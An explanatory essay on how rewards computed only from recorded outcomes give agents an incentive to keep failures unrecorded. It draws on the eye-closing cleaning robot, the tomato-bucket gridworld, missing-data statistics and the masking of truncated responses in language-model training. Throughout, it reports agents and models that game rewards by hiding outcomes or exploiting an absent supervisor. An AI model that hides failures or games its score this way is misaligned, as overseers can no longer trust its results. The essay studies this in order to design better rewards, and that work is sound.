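# Rewards defined only on measurable cases and the incentive to become unmeasurable

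## How a score comes to depend on what gets recorded

A performance score is a number calculated from records of an agent's work. The agent may be a computer program, a surgeon, a school or a factory. A school's test average covers only the pupils who sat the test, and a hospital's death rate covers only the patients whose outcomes it recorded. An agent that can influence what gets recorded can therefore raise its score by doing better work or by keeping its worse work out of the record, and the second is sometimes easier.

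In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined an office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns its reward "for not seeing any messes", they wrote, "it might simply close its eyes rather than ever cleaning anything up." They also suggested that it could cover a mess with something it can't see through, or hide from people who might point out new kinds of mess. The reward depends on what the robot sees, so it is the same whether the office is clean or the robot just can't see a mess.

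The designer in this example wants a clean office but has only the robot's partial view of it, and so computes the reward from that view. Amodei and colleagues point out that capping the reward, an easy repair, does not help here. A cap prevents unusually large rewards, but the robot that shuts its eyes receives only the ordinary reward for a clean office.

### Outcomes, records and the rule for the rest

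Each room the robot should clean is one case. The *outcome* of a case is how well it really went, whether or not anyone recorded it. In this example, the outcome is how clean the room is at the end of the evening. A case is a *recorded case* if its outcome reached the evaluator, the person or program that computes the score, and an *unrecorded case* otherwise. The *recording rate* is the share of all cases that are recorded, and the *recorded average* is the average outcome of the recorded cases.

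An evaluator has to handle gaps in the record somehow, and the method it uses is a *rule for unrecorded cases*. It might leave those cases out, give each a fixed value, or guess. An evaluator can adopt such a rule without noticing. For example, a spreadsheet that averages a column leaves cases out by skipping the blank cells. The robot's designer, probably by accident, adopted a generous rule that counts any room the robot did not see as free of mess.

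An agent has an *incentive to go unrecorded* when it can raise its score by making some outcomes unrecorded without improving them. Suppose the score is an average over *n* cases, and the rule credits each unrecorded case with the value *v*. Hiding a case with outcome *y* raises the score by (*v* − *y*)/*n*, so the agent gains by hiding any case with an outcome below *v*. If the evaluator instead leaves unrecorded cases out, the threshold is the recorded average *m*, because removing one case with outcome *y* from *n* recorded cases raises the average by (*m* − *y*)/(*n* − 1). Each time the agent hides a case below *m*, the average rises, and cases that were above the threshold can fall below it.

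### How training raises a score

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. The agent acts, and a human supervisor or an automatic program issues a number called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions, so that the agent collects more reward in total. The policy is often a neural network. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defines a policy as a rule that picks the next action based on the history of situations and *observed* rewards. The paper distinguishes the observed reward from the true reward, which reflects what the designer wanted. An ordinary learning agent can learn only from the observed reward.

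Language models are often trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares answers to the same question. The model writes a group of answers (64 in the DeepSeekMath runs), and a scoring program gives each one a reward. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, as *COPO* (2025) explains.

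GRPO is still widely used. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the dominant algorithm among the reasoning models it compares. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) applies GRPO to a model with under a billion parameters, and estimates that dropping the second network roughly halves the memory and compute needed for training.

Suppose a model writes four answers, and the one right answer earns 1 while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Now suppose the robot makes four attempts to clean a room, all of which leave it equally dirty, but the camera happens to face the wall during one of them. That attempt earns the 1 for a mess-free room and the other three earn 0. The advantages are the same as before, so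 the update makes the camera more likely to face the wall.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which an agent can raise its reward by blocking its own view. The agent moves around a small grid and waters tomato plants by stepping on them. At every step each plant has a 3% chance of drying out, and the reward is the number of plants that look watered. One cell holds a bucket. While the agent stays in that cell, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered to it. A hidden score, which the agent never receives, counts the plants that really are watered. The researchers trained two standard learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to use the bucket, and they got a high reward but a poor hidden score.

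Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on a text version of the same game without training them on it. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the visible reward and 3.41 on the hidden score. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.01 on both, so not every model shows the gap. This is weaker evidence than the 2017 result. In that experiment the reward itself shaped the behaviour, which is the process this section is about. In the newer test, the prompts did not tell the models the goal, so part of GPT-5-mini's gap may be confusion. Its visible reward was also far below the paper's estimated ceiling of about 55, which suggests that it spent only some of its time under the bucket.

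### The argument in four premises

The reasoning behind the robot and the tomatoes needs four things to be true:

1. The score uses the recorded outcomes plus some rule for the rest.
2. The agent's behaviour affects which outcomes reach the record.
3. Under that rule, some cases score better unrecorded than recorded.
4. Training or selection finds the behaviour that makes those cases unrecorded, at a cost it can bear.

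When all four conditions hold, some of the pressure to raise the score becomes pressure to keep outcomes from being recorded. Any of the conditions can fail, and the argument doesn't hold if one does.

Premise 1 is false for a cleaner on a fixed wage. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed that when a job has several parts, the best contract can be a wage that ignores measured performance. A cleaner paid this way has no financial incentive to hide a dirty room, but also none to clean it.

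Premise 2 fails only if something the agent can't influence determines what gets recorded. Amodei and colleagues discuss training in which the reward is visible on only a random subset of attempts, while the agent is still evaluated on all of them. If a die roll picks the rooms for inspection and the robot can affect neither the die nor the inspector, closing its eyes has no effect on which rooms get recorded.

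Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent always observes its reward, which rules out premise 2. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) belongs to a line of work that drops this assumption and lets actions affect whether a reward is observable, either immediately or much later. *Beyond Optimism* (2024), from the same line of work, uses the symbol ⊥ for a reward that the agent does not observe. In one example, the rewards become visible only after the agent walks to a button and pushes it.

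Changing what the robot is rewarded for can remove premise 3. If it earns reward for cleaning up messes instead of for not seeing any, an unseen mess earns it nothing, the same as a mess it sees and ignores. The robot then has no incentive to leave messes unrecorded by shutting its eyes. But this reward can introduce a different fault. Amodei and colleagues note that the robot may make messes in order to clean them up.

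Premise 4 can fail because hiding loses more reward than it gains. A robot with its eyes closed walks into desks, and if the score also deducts points for broken furniture, the robot may lose more than the (*v* − *y*)/*n* it gains by hiding a room. The premise can also fail because hiding never comes up in training. GRPO can only reinforce what the model has produced, and *RePO* (2025) points out that when every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

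Limited exploration can keep an agent from discovering concealment, but it probably doesn't offer much protection. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train models on a game in which a punishment tile that carries no reward gives a short cut to the goal, and the supervisor who would punish the agent is sometimes absent. A prompt urging the model to explore delayed its use of the short cut, but training converged on the short cut once the model had found it. In a boat-racing game from the same suite, the models fell into stepping back and forth on one rewarded tile and never sampled a policy of completing laps. Limited exploration can therefore also keep an agent that has discovered a bad habit from finding anything better.

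### Three failures that resemble it

If the robot keeps a log, it can falsify it by writing "clean" for a room it left dirty. The case is then recorded with the wrong outcome. Everitt and colleagues describe a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a human example: in 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught passing test answers to her pupils to improve her own performance rating. This was also falsification, since the pupils all had scores on file.

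False readings and missing readings are mathematically similar. Everitt and colleagues describe false readings with a corruption function, which maps the true reward in a situation to the observed one. An unrecorded case returns ⊥, meaning no number, until the evaluator's rule assigns one. After that, the difference doesn't matter to a learning agent, because it received a good reward for poor work in both cases. It does matter to the evaluator, because a false entry looks like any other entry, but an evaluator who knows how many cases there were can count the missing ones and change the rule.

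Everitt and colleagues also proved a lower bound on regret, the true reward a policy misses compared with the best policy. If nothing limits how observed and true reward may differ, then in the worst case any policy has at least half the regret of the worst possible policy. Knowing where the gaps are is one such limit, so the theorem does not cover that case.

The tomato game combines a gap in the record with a false entry. The bucket blocks the view of the plants, and the game then records them as watered. If the game instead logged "view blocked" at each such step, an evaluator could treat those steps as unrecorded and choose another rule for them.

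A different robot is rewarded for clean floors, and dust gathers on the shelves because nobody measures them. Holmstrom and Milgrom analysed this neglect of unmeasured tasks, using the examples of teachers who neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill students for standardized tests, and workers on piece rates who produce more goods of lower quality. In their model, an agent divides its effort among several tasks, and the employer sees noisy signals of the results. Stronger pay for one task draws effort away from the others, so the harder those others are to measure, the weaker the case for incentive pay on the first. The shelves were never part of the robot's score, however, and a high score still shows that the floors are clean. The robot that closes its eyes removes floors from a score that was meant to include them, so a high score no longer shows that anyone cleaned a floor.

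Finally, the camera's battery may die on some evenings, whatever the robot does. The missing recordings make the score less precise and may also bias it, depending on which of the three statistical classes of missing data they fall into. But the robot can't cause more of them by changing its behaviour, so premise 2 fails and the robot has no incentive to go unrecorded.

Gaps in measurement that an agent didn't cause can still spoil its behaviour if it can tell when they occur. In the absent supervisor game, which Leike and colleagues designed, a coin flip at the start of each round decides whether the supervisor is there. The agent can see the result, and it loses 30 points for stepping on the short cut if the supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. Both of their trained agents took the short cut when the supervisor was away. Leike and colleagues also mention a variant by Stuart Armstrong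 in which the agent can block the supervisor's view. In that variant the agent creates the gap itself, so premise 2 holds again.

Outside a designed game, the different kinds of gaps in the record are likely to occur together. A robot may have a weak battery and also often park with its camera facing the wall, and both leave the same blank in the log.

### Why no intention to hide is needed

Words like "hiding" suggest a motive, but the problem can arise without one. Suppose a manufacturer builds a hundred cleaning robots. All of them clean equally badly, but ten happen to carry the camera tilted towards the ceiling, so they see only half of the mess they leave. The manufacturer ranks the robots by how little mess their cameras record, keeps the best ten and copies their software into the next hundred. The whole second generation then points its cameras at the ceiling, even though no robot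 aimed to avoid seeing dirt and the manufacturer wanted clean offices all along.

Digital evolution, in which researchers breed computer programs by copying, varying and selecting them, works on the same principle. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected accounts from researchers whose programs had met the selection score in ways nobody intended. They compare the results to stories of a genie who grants the letter of a wish. They also note that evolution has no foresight or intention. Premise 4 requires little more than a score and a supply of variation, and evolution has both. Amodei and colleagues similarly write that when a learning agent comes across a flaw in its reward, the flaw is, from the agent's point of view, "not a bug, but simply how the environment works".

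Training can even strengthen a simple mistake. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's games, the agent must cross an island to a goal without stepping into the water, and it loses a point for every step. The smaller models mistook water tiles for the goal, probably because reaching either one ends the round. An agent that drowned early lost fewer points than one that wandered, so GRPO reinforced the error.

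The same reasoning applies to institutions. If hospitals are ranked by their average recorded outcome, and the top ones get more money and patients, the ranking favours any hospital whose worst cases are missing from the records, whether through carelessness or by design. Evidence that no one at the hospital meant to conceal anything therefore doesn't show that the ranking is sound.

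## Missing-data theory when the agent affects what is missing

Statisticians have worked out how much missing data biases an average and when an evaluator can correct the error. They developed this theory mostly for gaps that nobody set out to profit from, such as lost forms and unanswered questionnaires. Much of it still holds for an agent that gains by hiding its failures. The main exception is the assumption that the pattern of gaps stays the same when the agent's behaviour changes.

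Suppose a company gives a software agent 100 jobs, 60 easy and 40 hard. Each job either succeeds or fails, and the company can choose among three policies for the agent:

| Policy | Successes on 60 easy jobs | Successes on 40 hard jobs | Hard jobs on record | True successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 (90%) | 12 (30%) | 40 | 66 |
| B | 54 (90%) | 8 (20%) | 10 | 62 |
| C | 54 (90%) | 20 (50%) | 40 | 74 |

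Policy B is the worst of the three at hard jobs, and it hides three quarters of them without regard to how they turned out. Its success rate is therefore 20% on both the hidden and the recorded hard jobs. A company that could see every outcome would prefer C to A, and A to B.

### Rubin's three classes

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps and work with the data that remain. The answer depends on what affects the chance that a value is missing, and statisticians now sort gaps into three classes accordingly. Wendland, Zubia and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-MDPs*, illustrate all three with a doctor who monitors a patient's temperature and heart rate.

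- Data are *missing completely at random* if the chance of a gap has nothing to do with any of the data. A loosely attached thermometer sometimes fails to give a reading, whatever the patient's temperature.
- Data are *missing at random* if the chance of a gap depends only on values that the analyst can see. The recorded temperature influences whether the heart rate is missing, as it would if nurses took the pulse only of patients with a fever.
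- Data are *missing not at random* if the chance of a gap depends on the missing values themselves, even after the analyst allows for everything visible. The temperature influences whether the temperature reading is missing, as it would if feverish patients pulled the thermometer off.

Data in the middle class, "missing at random", can have gaps that follow a very strong pattern, as long as the visible data account for that pattern. The name is misleading because it suggests a coin toss. In *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found that textbooks and papers used the term for at least two different conditions, often citing Rubin for both. They also note that Rubin's 1976 paper never mentions "missing completely at random", although the classification is usually named after him.

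The class also depends on what the evaluator knows about each case. If the company's log marks every job as easy or hard, policy B's gaps are missing at random, because B hides 75% of hard jobs and no easy ones, and within each difficulty level the outcome doesn't affect whether a job is hidden. If the log leaves out difficulty, the same gaps are missing not at random, because B hides 24 of its 38 failures but only 6 of its 62 successes, and nothing in the log accounts for the difference.

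### The bias of the recorded average

For a case chosen at random, let Y be its outcome, and let R be 1 if the evaluator has a record of that outcome and 0 otherwise. The true average is E[Y], the recording rate is P(R = 1), and the recorded average is E[Y | R = 1], the expected outcome given that it was recorded.

The product YR equals Y for a recorded case and 0 for any other, so

E[YR] = E[Y | R = 1] × P(R = 1).

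The covariance of Y and R measures how far they rise and fall together. Its definition is Cov(Y, R) = E[YR] − E[Y] × E[R], and E[R] is just P(R = 1). Putting the first equation into the second gives

Cov(Y, R) = P(R = 1) × (E[Y | R = 1] − E[Y]),

and dividing by the recording rate gives the bias of the recorded average:

E[Y | R = 1] − E[Y] = Cov(Y, R) / P(R = 1).

Policy B has 70 jobs on record, and 56 of them are successes, so its recorded average is 80%. Its true average is 62%. The covariance is 0.56 − 0.62 × 0.70 = 0.126. Dividing by the recorded share, 0.70, gives 0.18, which is the gap of 18 percentage points between the two averages.

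The number of cases does not appear in the formula, so if B did a million jobs in the same proportions, its recorded average would still be 18 points too high. For a given covariance, a lower recording rate makes the error larger. The error is zero when outcomes and recording are uncorrelated, as they are when data are missing completely at random.

The bias can run in either direction. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) describes online advertising in which the most valuable sales are the most likely to go missing, because a customer clicks on a phone and later buys on a desktop computer. A click that leads to no purchase is easy to observe. The covariance between a sale's value and its being recorded is therefore negative, and the recorded average makes the advertising look worse than it is.

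Rearranging the formula shows that the recorded average equals the true average plus Cov(Y, R) / P(R = 1). An agent can therefore raise its score either by doing better work, which raises the true average, or by hiding bad outcomes, which raises the covariance term.

When data are missing at random, the evaluator can apply the formula separately within each visible group. Among B's hard jobs the covariance is zero, so the recorded success rate of 20% is correct for all hard jobs. The overall average is wrong only because hard jobs make up 10 of the 70 recorded jobs but 40 of the 100 real ones. The evaluator can correct this by counting each recorded hard job four times, the inverse of its 25% chance of being recorded. This gives 54 + 4 × 2 = 62 successes, the true total. If B hid all 40 hard jobs, weighting would not help because there would be no recorded hard jobs to weight.

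### Manski's bounds

The economist Charles Manski asked in 1989 what an analyst can conclude without assuming anything about why data are missing. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give the derivation for outcomes between 0 and 1. Write *r* for the recording rate, *m* for the recorded average and *u* for the average outcome of the unrecorded cases. The true average is

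*m* × *r* + *u* × (1 − *r*).

The evaluator knows *m* and *r* but not *u*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The true average therefore lies somewhere between *m* × *r* and *m* × *r* + (1 − *r*). These bounds differ by 1 − *r*, the share of unrecorded cases. For policy B the bounds are 56% and 86%, 30 points apart because 30 of the 100 jobs are missing.

The interval can be too wide to be useful. Dominitz and Manski give the example of American election polling in May 2024, when 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had responded. Without assumptions about those who didn't respond, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Polling more people at the same response rate would not narrow the interval.

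Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recounts that the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similarly cautious treatment of survey non-response in 1954, but by 1977 Cochran had decided that it produced numbers too large to be useful. Manski replies that a wide interval accurately reflects how little the data establish, and that analysts should narrow it only with assumptions they can defend. For example, if the company had good reason to believe that B's hidden jobs went no better than its recorded ones, it could lower the upper bound from 86% to 80%.

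### Why the recorded data cannot settle the class

The log for policy B contains 54 successes in 60 easy jobs, 2 successes in 10 hard jobs, and 30 blanks. An agent that hid hard jobs regardless of their outcome could have produced it, in which case about 6 of the hidden jobs succeeded and the true total is about 62 successes. A weaker agent that hid only failures could have produced the same log, but then the true total is 56 and the data are missing not at random. Both agents leave identical logs, so no statistical test on the log can tell them apart.

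*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) makes the same point about reinforcement learning. An evaluator cannot tell from the observed data alone whether the gaps depend on something unobserved, and must either assume an answer or collect a different kind of data, for example by inspecting some of the hidden jobs.

Researchers have long disagreed about how readily to assume that data are missing at random. According to Dominitz and Manski, Rubin argued in 1977 that the assumption becomes more believable as the analyst records more background information about each case, because that information is then more likely to explain the gaps. Manski replies that this isn't guaranteed, since data can be missing at random given a few background variables but no longer so when the analyst adds another. He thinks the assumption is highly credible perhaps only in an ideal randomized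 experiment, where chance determines which outcomes go unseen.

Economists had a particular reason for doubt, because in their standard model of the labour market, people take a job only if it pays more than some personal minimum, so wages below that minimum never appear in the data. People create these gaps by responding to the wage itself, which is what the economist wants to measure. An agent under pressure to hide its failures is in much the same position. Logging more about each task helps if the agent hides kinds of tasks that the log identifies, such as hard ones, but it helps much less if the agent sees how a task turns out before deciding whether to hide it.

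### When each policy makes its own gaps

Both sides of that dispute usually treat the pattern of gaps as a fact about the data, which the analyst has to estimate or make assumptions about. The pattern can be written as the probability *e*(*x*, *y*) that a case with visible features *x* and outcome *y* is recorded. If the agent's behaviour affects recording, there is *policy-dependent missingness*. The probability is then written *e*<sub>π</sub>(*x*, *y*), and it can change whenever training changes the policy π.

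Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, describe the same difficulty for classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as "admit" and "reject". The choice of classifier affects which data go missing. Their main example is an American college applicant who takes both standard admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT, and reports only the better score. The college can't distinguish this applicant from one who took a single test. If it admits people who report only one high score, applicants with one high and one low score will withhold the low one. A college studying past applications would therefore see gaps that its old admissions rule had produced. Krishnaswamy and colleagues design classifiers that remove the reason to withhold a score.

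The 100 jobs show how a correction can go wrong in this way. Suppose the company estimates its weights from policy A's log. A hides nothing, so every weight is 1, and policy B scores 80% when the company applies those weights to it. The company could not detect this error from A's log. As Seaman and colleagues explain, Rubin's original definition concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, so a complete dataset like A's log always counts as missing at random.

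Estimating the weights from policy B's log creates the opposite problem. The company now counts every recorded hard job four times, which is right for B. But policy C has all 40 of its hard jobs on record, so they count as 160. C's weighted average is (54 + 4 × 20) / (60 + 160), or 61%. This is just below B's 62%, although C completed 12 more jobs successfully.

Estimating new weights for every policy solves both of these problems, but not a third. Suppose further training leaves B's work unchanged but teaches it to hide hard jobs only after they fail. It still hides 30 of the 40 hard jobs, so the company again calculates a weight of 4. But the 10 recorded hard jobs now include all 8 of B's successes, so the weighted total is 54 + 4 × 8 = 86. The score rises by 24 points while the true total stays at 62.

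#### What the published methods assume

Several methods in reinforcement learning allow for missing data, and they differ in how much an agent may affect the gaps. Wei and colleagues work on off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a new policy would do using data from an old one. They let the chance of recording a reward depend on the situation, the action and the reward itself, so their method covers data that are missing not at random. They fill the gaps using what happens next. For example, a patient who skips a quality-of-life questionnaire still has later laboratory results, which carry information about the missing answer. They tested the method on simulated data and on hospital records of patients with sepsis.

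In Wei and colleagues' model, the old and new policies share one recording mechanism. A new policy can change how many rewards go missing by choosing different actions, but the chance of recording a given reward after a given action in a given situation must stay the same. The model could cover an agent that hides jobs, provided hiding is one of the actions in the log and the old policy sometimes did it. It does not cover a way of hiding that the old policy never used, because it requires a limit on how much likelier the new policy is than the old one to take any action. Every possible reward must also have some chance of being recorded, so the model does not cover an agent that always hides its failures.

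Wendland and colleagues treat missingness as a fixed property of the environment, which an algorithm can learn from past data and then plan around. The planning accounts for the fact that the agent may prefer situations where it sees more. But the agent's reward depends on what actually happened, whether or not it was observed. A missing observation can only deprive the agent of information, so the agent has no incentive to go unrecorded. Their guarantees also don't cover cases where a value affects whether it is itself missing.

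It is sometimes reasonable to assume a fixed pattern of missing data. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (Lei, Sahoo and Wager, 2023) uses a medical or social trial to choose a treatment policy for a wider population, while allowing for volunteers who may not represent that population. The participants joined before the new policy existed, so it cannot have influenced who took part.

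In online learning, an agent learns as it acts. Chasalow, Wu and Murphy (2025) note in *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL* that when such an agent fills in a missing value with a guess, it then acts on that guess, and the action determines what data it collects next. An early guess can therefore affect the later evidence about whether that guess was right, even if the agent has no influence over which values go missing.

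#### Evidence that corrections fail when the gaps change

Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, studied how a prediction program is affected when only the pattern of missing data changes. They found that a regional healthcare provider's records marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, while public health data put the region's true figure between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably been vaccinated at pharmacies or stadiums that never informed the hospitals. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would suddenly jump without any change in the patients.

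They proved that a linear predictor fitted to the old pattern of missing data can do arbitrarily worse on the new one than always guessing the average. A simple case shows part of the reason. Suppose two measurements carry the same information, and the old records almost always include the second and rarely the first. The best predictor for those records relies on the second. If the new records almost always include the first instead, that predictor has little information to use.

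The theorem by Zhou and colleagues concerns prediction when inputs are missing purely by chance, so it is not direct evidence about agents that hide outcomes. It shows that a change in the pattern of missing data can be enough to make a correction fail, even when nobody is hiding anything. They also found that the problem is much smaller if the records distinguish missing values from real zeros. If missing values are marked, and whether a value is missing depends only on fully observed data, the best possible predictor is the same before and after the change.

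People's reactions to a model can also change which data are missing. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, considers a model that predicts heart disease from doctors' records. Doctors tend not to measure cholesterol in patients who seem healthy, so the model can treat a missing measurement as a good sign. Once doctors learn this, they may change whom they test, so that a missing measurement no longer indicates good health. He calls this "the curse of knowing".

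Groenwold simulated the effect with 20,000 artificial patients, about half of whom lacked the measurement. He scored each method by how often it gave a patient with the disease a higher risk than a patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. While the pattern held, a model that used the blanks as information scored 0.699, and multiple imputation, which fills the blanks with plausible values, scored 0.622. When the blanks fell on a random half of the patients instead, the first model dropped to 0.541 and multiple imputation rose to 0.663.

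The simulation shows what would happen if doctors changed their habits, but it doesn't show that they do. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*, a later study of the same technique, still describes the effect on doctors as hypothetical, and it cites work in which using which values were missing as a predictor improved predictions. Doctors have no particular reason to fool the model. An agent in training has a stronger reason to change its habits, because its reward depends on them.

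### Outcomes that do not exist

All of this assumes that every unrecorded case has an outcome that somebody could in principle have recorded, but some cases have no such outcome. If a trial measures patients' quality of life after a year, a patient who moved away still has a quality of life that the researchers failed to record, while a patient who died has none to record. Statisticians call this *truncation by death*.

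Treating the two alike can make a better treatment look worse. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients survive under an old treatment, with an average quality of life of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. A new treatment leaves those 80 just as well off and saves 10 frail patients, whose quality of life is 0.30. The average among survivors falls to (56 + 3) / 90, or about 0.66, even though no patient is worse off.

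The bias formula cannot correct this comparison, because E[Y] has no meaning when Y does not exist for some patients. Manski's bounds don't help either, because they would assign each dead patient an unknown quality of life between 0 and 1. Researchers can give death its own value on the scale, which is a moral judgement as much as a statistical one. They can also compare only the patients who would survive under either treatment, but each patient receives just one, so researchers can't be certain who those patients are.

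In the 100-job example, B's hidden jobs have outcomes, because each customer received either working software or broken software. If B had refused those jobs instead, they would have neither succeeded nor failed, and the company would have to decide what a refusal is worth. It could avoid the question by choosing an outcome that exists for every job, such as whether the customer has working software by Friday. Refused and failed jobs would then both count against the agent. If the company keeps its original measure, it should at least record which blanks in its log are refusals and which are missing reports.

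### The 100 jobs under six rules

Policies A and C have no gaps, so their scores are the same under every rule that uses the ordinary scale. Policy B's score depends entirely on the rule for unrecorded cases:

| Rule for hidden jobs | A | B | C | B ranks above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 66 | 80 | 74 | A and C |
| Count them as successes | 66 | 86 | 74 | A and C |
| Pay 0.5 for each | 66 | 71 | 74 | A |
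| +1 for success, −1 for failure, 0 for hidden | 32 | 42 | 48 | A |
| Count them as failures | 66 | 56 | 74 | neither |
| Weight recorded hard jobs by 1/0.25 | 66 | 62 | 74 | neither |

The first two rules give the worst policy, B, the highest score. A company that kept the highest-scoring policy under either rule would have 12 fewer successful jobs than under C.

Paying 0.5 for each hidden job is the same rule as scoring +1, −1 and 0, because doubling the first set of scores and subtracting 100 gives the second. On the second scale, a hidden job's zero is halfway between a success and a failure. B succeeds on only one hard job in five, so it scores higher when its hard jobs are hidden. Both versions rank C first, so a company that can choose C will do so. If training never finds C, because getting better at hard jobs is difficult, the highest-scoring policy left is B.

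Counting hidden jobs as failures ranks the three policies correctly but scores B six points too low. It can also penalize an agent for missing records it did not cause. If a fault in the company's log lost 30 of C's hard jobs at random, C would have about 5 recorded successes on hard jobs and would score 59, below A. Weighting is the only rule here that gives B its true score. It works because the company knows which jobs were hard and B ignores outcomes when choosing which jobs to hide.

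The 56 and 86 in the table are also Manski's bounds for B. Any fixed reward *v* between 0 and 1 gives B a score between them, 56 + 30*v*. B scores higher than A when *v* is more than one third, and higher than C when *v* is more than 0.6.

A rule can rank the policies correctly and still reward hiding. If the rule gives 0.25 points for each hidden job, B scores 63.5, below A's 66. But B would score only 62 if it did the same work without hiding any jobs. To remove B's gain from hiding, the rule must give no more than 0.2 points per hidden job, which is B's success rate on those jobs.

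## Leaving unrecorded cases out: training language models

In the 100-job example, a company that left hidden jobs out of its average ranked its worst agent first. Developers who train language models face a similar choice about whether to leave out responses that are cut off before the final answer. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, often in thousands of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and developers cap the length because long responses are slow and expensive to generate. If the model hits the cap while it is still working, the result is a *truncated response*, which has no final answer. A program that grades mathematics by comparing the final answer with the correct one therefore has nothing to compare.

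The outcome of a response cut off by the length cap depends on how people will use the model. If users will impose the same cap, the response has failed, because they would get no answer. If they will allow more room, the outcome is whether the model would have reached the right answer, which the grading program has no record of. Developers often start training with a low cap and raise it in stages, so a response that fails at one stage might have succeeded at the next.

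### Failing or masking a truncated response

The usual rule gives a truncated response the same reward as a wrong answer. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that this can penalize sound reasoning just for being long. It instead uses *overlong filtering*, which *masks* truncated responses, leaving them out of the calculation that updates the model. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO reached 30% accuracy, and adding the filter raised this to 36%.

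The same recipe later penalized length again. The penalty is zero for the first 16,384 tokens, then grows steadily over the next 4,096 to a full point. A response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point, on a scale where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. Another change had already brought accuracy to 38%, and this penalty raised it to 41%.

### The gradient of the recorded average

The effect of masking on training follows from a short calculation. Take a single question. Let Y be 1 if a response is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let R be 1 if the response finishes under the cap and 0 if the cap cuts it off. The policy gives each possible response a probability π. The recorded average is

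J = E[Y | R = 1] = E[YR] / P(R = 1).

Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises the score fastest, which is the gradient, written ∇. The parameters affect how likely each response is, but not whether a given response is right or how long it is. Since ∇π = π∇log π, the two parts of the fraction have the gradients

∇E[YR] = E[YR ∇log π] and ∇P(R = 1) = E[R ∇log π].

The quotient rule combines them:

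∇J = (∇E[YR] − J∇P(R = 1)) / P(R = 1) = E[1{R = 1}(Y − J)∇log π] / P(R = 1).

The symbol 1{R = 1} equals 1 for a finished response and 0 for a truncated one, so truncated responses add nothing to the sum. The update makes a finished response more likely if it scores above the recorded average and less likely if it scores below. A developer who drops truncated responses and compares the others with their own average is therefore training the model to raise the recorded average. GRPO also divides by a standard deviation, but for any one question this changes the size of the step, not its direction.

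### The Skywork experiment

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, tested what happens when a model trains on this objective. They began by splitting accuracy into two factors. A truncated response scores zero, so for each question

overall accuracy = share of responses that finish × accuracy of the responses that finish.

A model can raise the product by finishing more often or by answering better. He and colleagues saw both in the first stage of training a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with a cap of 8,000 tokens. The cap cut off about 40% of responses at the start. Overall accuracy rose during the first 100 steps, mainly because the model finished more often. The accuracy of its finished responses fell sharply over the same steps, then recovered slightly.

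They wanted training to improve the answers as well as shorten them, so they tried masking. They compared three variants on another seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, again with an 8K cap, and sampled 16 responses to each question. Each variant computes a response's advantage from its reward *r*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise:

- *No-Adv-Mask* fails truncated responses. Every response gets (*r* − mean of all 16) / (standard deviation of all 16).
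- *Adv-Mask-Before* removes truncated responses before taking the average. A finished response gets (*r* − mean of the finished ones) / (standard deviation of the finished ones), and a truncated response gets 0.
- *Adv-Mask-After* removes them after taking the average. A finished response gets (*r* − mean of all 16) / (standard deviation of all 16), and a truncated response gets 0.

Adv-Mask-Before, the variant that follows the gradient of the recorded average, raised the accuracy of finished responses. But overall accuracy on the training questions fell, and the share of truncated responses grew steadily. He and colleagues wrote that this "appears to be a form of reward hacking", the usual term for scoring well in a way the designer did not want. Under the other two variants, overall accuracy kept rising, although the accuracy of finished responses dropped sharply at first. Adv-Mask-After's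 results were generally between those of the other two.

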